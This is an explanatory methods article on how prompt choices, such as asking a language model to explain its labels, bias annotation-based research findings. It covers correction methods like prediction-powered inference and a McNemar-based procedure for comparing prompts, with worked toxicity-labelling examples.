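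Shifts that affect only one group are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic on both a football forum and a gardening forum, and that with a label-only prompt the model labels 12.5% of comments toxic on each. Football fans trade friendly insults, and when the prompt also asks for an explanation, the model starts to label this banter toxic. Its false positive rate rises from 5% to 15% on the football forum and stays at 5% on the gardening forum, while its true positive rate remains 80% on both. The model now labels 21.5% of football comments and 12.5% of gardening comments toxic, a gap of nine points between two equally toxic forums.

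Collecting more comments would only make this false gap more statistically significant. Experiments on explanation prompts rarely report error rates by group, so it is unclear how often asking for an explanation has this effect.

### Wrong conclusions in 37 annotation tasks

In the largest test of how labelling errors affect findings, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets. The tasks included labelling hate speech, political stance and the tone of campaign advertisements. They used 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

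They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses grouped the texts by information that came with the dataset, such as an author's party or gender. The rest grouped them by keyword, by length or at random.

For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, did not show one where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction. The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

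| Labels from | Overall error | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.6% | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but they reported false ones about as often as the smallest model. GPT-4o reported a difference for 26.3% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and Llama 3.2 1B did for 25.8%. Newer models may do better.

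This definition of a wrong conclusion is strict near the 0.05 threshold. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, that counts as an error, although the two results hardly differ. Error rates peaked near the threshold, at close to 70%, but remained substantial for p-values far from it. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the results may not apply to disputed texts.

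Higher accuracy made wrong conclusions less likely but did not rule them out. On a task using essays by eleven-year-olds, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 93% but still gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. On another task, judging whether tweets were relevant to a topic, labels with an F1 of 96% led to wrong conclusions in 16% of cases. F1 depends on how many errors a model makes, not on which group of texts they fall in. For several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 and purely random errors. This is consistent with models concentrating their errors in particular groups, as in the football example.

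Baumann and colleagues almost certainly did not vary whether they asked models for explanations. They limited every reply to 20 tokens and wrote their paraphrased prompts so that models would return only the label. Their error rates therefore don't include any shift in labels that an explanation might cause.

The study also reports that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions. This is only weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because the analysis covered only whether the prompt had examples and how detailed it was. It also held accuracy constant, which removes any effect a prompt has by making labels more or less accurate. Elsewhere in the study, the best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than ten points of F1 on average.

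A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This was still true for 69.7% of them when only the seven best models were used. The name "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. The same seems true of choosing a prompt, so the option of asking for explanations would give a researcher one more error profile to choose from.

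### A false rise in toxicity

A study of online conversations shows how a model's errors can produce a specific false finding. Earlier research had concluded that discussions become more toxic as they go on, mostly using Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google is shutting down at the end of 2026. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether labels from language models would show the same trend as human labels. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each labelled by several crowdworkers, and measured how toxicity changes with each level of reply.

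The toxic share falls by 0.12 percentage points per level in the human labels but rises by 0.93 points per level in the labels of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, using Haiku's labels instead of the human ones changed the result (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither) in 70% to 100% of cases.

Most of the false rise comes from second-person words such as "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "you" replaced by "they". Haiku's false positive rate also rises with thread depth, because replies deep in a thread usually address another commenter. Second-person words appear in 23% of the non-toxic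 comments that open a thread and in 61% of those at least six levels down.

To check the cause, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in all 24,116 second-person comments in a sample and had Haiku label both versions. This removed 67% of the distortion (the difference between Haiku's slope and the human one). When the prompt also included the parent comment, Haiku's distortion among replies grew, and replacing the pronouns removed much less of it.

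The study's main equation extends the one for the two forums:

measured slope = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true slope + the part due to false positives that vary with depth + the part due to true positives that vary with depth

Errors that are equally common at every depth only shrink the slope. The other two terms can create a rise or reverse a fall. False positives whose rate varies with depth account for 90% of Haiku's distortion.

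Every labelling prompt was a request for a single letter or a number, not for reasons, and most allowed only five tokens of output. But one variant turned on extended thinking, which makes Haiku reason before it answers. On a 5% sample of the articles, this raised the distortion from 1.24 to 2.07 points per level. The result comes from one model and one corpus, and requesting a written explanation might have a different effect. It is still the most direct evidence that reasoning can make a false finding worse, because the texts, human labels and question stayed the same.

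Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt raised Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance, from 0.25 to 0.27, but it increased the distortion by 0.29 points per level. Yue and Vance prove that even labels with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 on these comments. A researcher who compared label-only and explanation prompts by agreement alone could therefore choose the one that distorts the finding more.

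### Correction with a random sample of human labels

A random sample of human labels can remove the bias without anyone knowing what caused it. The researcher runs the model on all the texts, has people label a random sample of them, and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in that sample:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

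A toxic label counts as 1 and a non-toxic label as 0, so the difference is +1 when the model misses a toxic comment, −1 when it wrongly flags a non-toxic one, and 0 when the labels agree.

Let *M* be the share of all the texts that the model gives a particular label, and *H* the share that people would give that label if they labelled them all. In a random sample labelled by both, the expected difference between the human and model shares is *H* − *M*. Adding this difference to *M* gives an expected corrected share of *M* + (*H* − *M*) = *H*. If asking for an explanation raises *M* from 24% to 34%, the expected correction falls by 10 percentage points, so the choice of prompt affects the precision of the corrected share but does not bias it.

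Suppose 20% of 100,000 comments are toxic. As in the example at the start, a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% with a label-only prompt. With explanations, these rates rise to 90% and 20%. People label a random sample of 500 comments. For simplicity, suppose this sample has exactly the same proportions as the full set, so 100 of its comments are toxic.

| | Label-only | With explanation | Human labels alone |
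|---|---|---|---|
| Model's share in all texts | 24% | 34% | |
| Toxic comments missed in sample | 20 | 10 | |
| Mistaken flags in sample | 40 | 80 | |
| Average difference | −4 points | −14 points | |
| Estimated share | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Standard error | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another. With the label-only prompt, 60 of the 500 differences are +1 or −1 and their average is −0.04, so their variance is 60/500 − 0.04², or 0.118. The standard error is the square root of 0.118/500, which is 0.015. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 17% to 23%. (In a real sample the two corrected shares would differ slightly by chance.)

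Combining the label-only model's labels with the 500 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 675 human labels alone would, so the model is as useful here as about 175 extra human labels. With the explanation prompt, the model's labels are wrong so often that the corrected estimate is no more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. If the model were much more accurate, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which would otherwise take about 3,100 human labels.

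Less accurate labels can still produce a more precise corrected estimate. Falcon-7B's toxicity labels became less accurate when it had to explain them, but if people labelled 500 comments from that dataset, the corrected share of toxic comments would have a standard error of about 2.1 points with explanations and 2.5 without. This is because Falcon flagged nearly every comment when it explained its labels, and the correction works well when the error is nearly constant. The human labels alone would give a smaller standard error, 1.7 points.

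### Prediction-powered inference and related methods

This correction is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight *w*:

corrected share = human share in the sample + *w* × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the correction above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.6 for the label-only prompt and 0.5 for the explanation prompt, and the standard errors fall to 1.35 and 1.44 points. At these weights, the choice of prompt barely matters here, and both prompts give smaller standard errors than human labels alone.

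Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also published in 2023, uses the same principle for regressions and other analyses. Researchers can give some texts a higher chance of selection, such as those that matter most to the finding, as long as they know every text's chance and none is zero. A text with half the usual chance then gets twice the weight. The model's output can be a probability instead of a label, or an average of its scores with and without reasoning.

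These methods rely on several assumptions:

- Chance must decide which texts people label. Checking only the texts on which the model seems unsure would miss its confident mistakes.
- The same model, prompt and settings must label the sample and everything else.
- The researcher should choose the prompt using other texts. If people try ten prompts on the sample and keep the one that agrees best with it, the measured differences will tend to be too small.
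- The human labels define the target. If annotators share a bias, the corrected estimate will have it too.
- The sample must contain enough of the texts that drive the finding.

Yue and Vance illustrate the last point with simulated studies. With 250 human labels, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the correct value only 89% of the time on average, and 55% in the worst case. Many failures involved statistics that depended heavily on a few comments in small threads, and a small random sample usually missed those comments. Their method selects such comments more often. With it, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity seen in Haiku's labels, but even 8,000 weren't enough to distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no change.

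Correction can also make analyses miss real differences. When Baumann and colleagues combined human and model labels without correcting for errors, they found differences for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. Correction brought this close to the intended 5%, but the analyses then missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. One possible reason, suggested by the explanation prompt in the worked example, is that labels with many errors can add as much noise as information. Correction performed better in Yue and Vance's simulations. With 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, both PPI++ and design-based supervised learning typically gave narrower intervals than the human labels alone.

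### Inverting the error rates

An older correction estimates the model's true and false positive rates from human labels and solves the toxicity identity for the base rate:

base rate = (share labelled toxic − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This works well when the rates are far apart and equal across groups. In the case where the football forum is truly more toxic, it recovers 10% and 20% from either prompt's labels. For the gardening forum with explanations, it gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 10%.

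When the true and false positive rates are close, the formula magnifies any error in them because it divides by the gap between them. Falcon's rates with explanations were about 93.3% and 91.2%, and it labelled 91.6% of comments toxic. The correct base rate is 17%, but the formula would give 44% if a researcher estimated the false positive rate one point too low, and −58%, which is impossible, if the estimate were one point too high. Adding the average difference avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the gap.

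Inversion can also enlarge a false difference between groups. In the case where both forums are equally toxic, a researcher who pooled equal numbers of comments from each would find a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Correcting both forums with these rates gives toxicity estimates of 3.6% for gardening and 16.4% for football, so the false gap grows from 9 points to almost 13. Inversion also increased the false rise in Haiku's labels from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because it divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which were 65.1% and 18.8%.

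Estimating the rates separately for each group would solve this problem, but it takes more human labels, and the formula would still be unstable in any group where the two rates are close.

### Human labels influenced by a model

All of these corrections need human labels that the model hasn't influenced. Showing annotators the model's label and asking them to approve or change it may influence their answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators, two models and two datasets on subjective topics. The annotators gave 7,000 labels in total, some with model suggestions and some without.

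The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident. Annotators often adopted the suggested labels, which changed the label distribution significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the models against the assisted annotators' labels, the models' measured performance also rose significantly.

Annotators who are influenced by the model's labels would bring back the bias that a correction sample is meant to remove. Suppose that annotators in the worked example see the model's labels and accept half of those they would otherwise have rejected. The average difference shrinks from −14 to −7 points with the explanation prompt and from −4 to −2 with the label-only prompt. The corrected shares are then 27% and 22% instead of 20% for both, so the result again depends on the prompt. The extra agreement with the model also lowers the standard error for the explanation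 prompt from 1.8 to 1.3 points, which makes the biased estimate look more precise.

Annotators should therefore label the validation sample without seeing the model's output. A fluent justification might influence them more than a bare label, though the published summary of the experiment doesn't mention testing this. People who check explanations for other reasons, such as auditing, can do so after recording their own labels.

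### A procedure for comparing prompts

Before looking at the results, a researcher should decide on the prompt, including whether it asks for an explanation and where the explanation goes, as well as the model's reasoning setting and how to handle unusable replies. Trying out prompts first is reasonable, but it requires human labels. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people repeatedly revised a prompt for five-point sentiment labels on tweets without first labelling any tweets themselves. Only nine ended up with more accurate labels from the model, judged against the labels the participants gave at the end.

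Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five toxicity datasets in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* and found that improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. The models were about as confident when they applied the wrong definition of toxicity as when they applied the right one, so high confidence can't replace a human check.

The researcher should next run the chosen prompt and the alternative on the same sample. The two prompts should differ only in whether they ask for an explanation. The researcher should also run one of them twice to show how many labels change by chance, and can then publish a transition table, divided by human label. The table below is invented and matches the 500 comments in the worked example.

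| | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged under both prompts | 76 | 32 | 108 |
| Flagged only with label-only prompt | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Flagged only with explanation | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Never flagged | 6 | 312 | 318 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the change in the share of flagged comments. It uses only the comments whose label changed, because the others contribute nothing to the difference. If asking for an explanation had no overall effect, a comment that changed would be as likely to lose a flag as to gain one, like a coin toss. Here 62 comments gained a flag and 12 lost one. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

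(62 − 12)² / (62 + 12) = 33.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time. When fewer than about 25 labels change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The same test works for accuracy. The explanation prompt corrected 22 labels (14 toxic comments newly flagged and 8 mistaken flags removed) and made 52 correct labels wrong. The statistic is (52 − 22)² / 74, or 12.2, so the loss of accuracy is also significant. For sentiment, a researcher can test each label against all the others, or use the Stuart–Maxwell test, which compares all the label totals at once.

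McNemar's test misses label changes that cancel out, and with 100,000 comments, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The test also assumes that comments are independent, which is doubtful if many come from the same author or thread. A researcher should therefore also report the size of the change, which here is 10 points with a 95% interval from about 7 to 13.

Finally, the researcher should compare error rates between the groups in the study. Suppose people label 400 comments from each of the two equally toxic forums. When asked for explanations, the model wrongly flags 18 of the 360 non-toxic gardening comments (5%) and 54 of the 360 non-toxic football comments (15%). The difference of 10 points has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

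The true positive rates are much harder to compare because each sample contains only 40 toxic comments. The standard error of the difference between them is about 9 points, so the researcher could easily miss a gap of 15 points. Sampling more of the comments that the model flagged would help, as long as the analysis gives those comments less weight.

When the error rates differ, the researcher can correct each forum's share separately. Adding the average differences, −2.5 points for gardening and −11.5 for football, lowers the shares from 12.5% and 21.5% to 10% each. The corrected gap is zero with a standard error of 2.3 points, and its 95% interval excludes the nine-point gap in the model's uncorrected labels.
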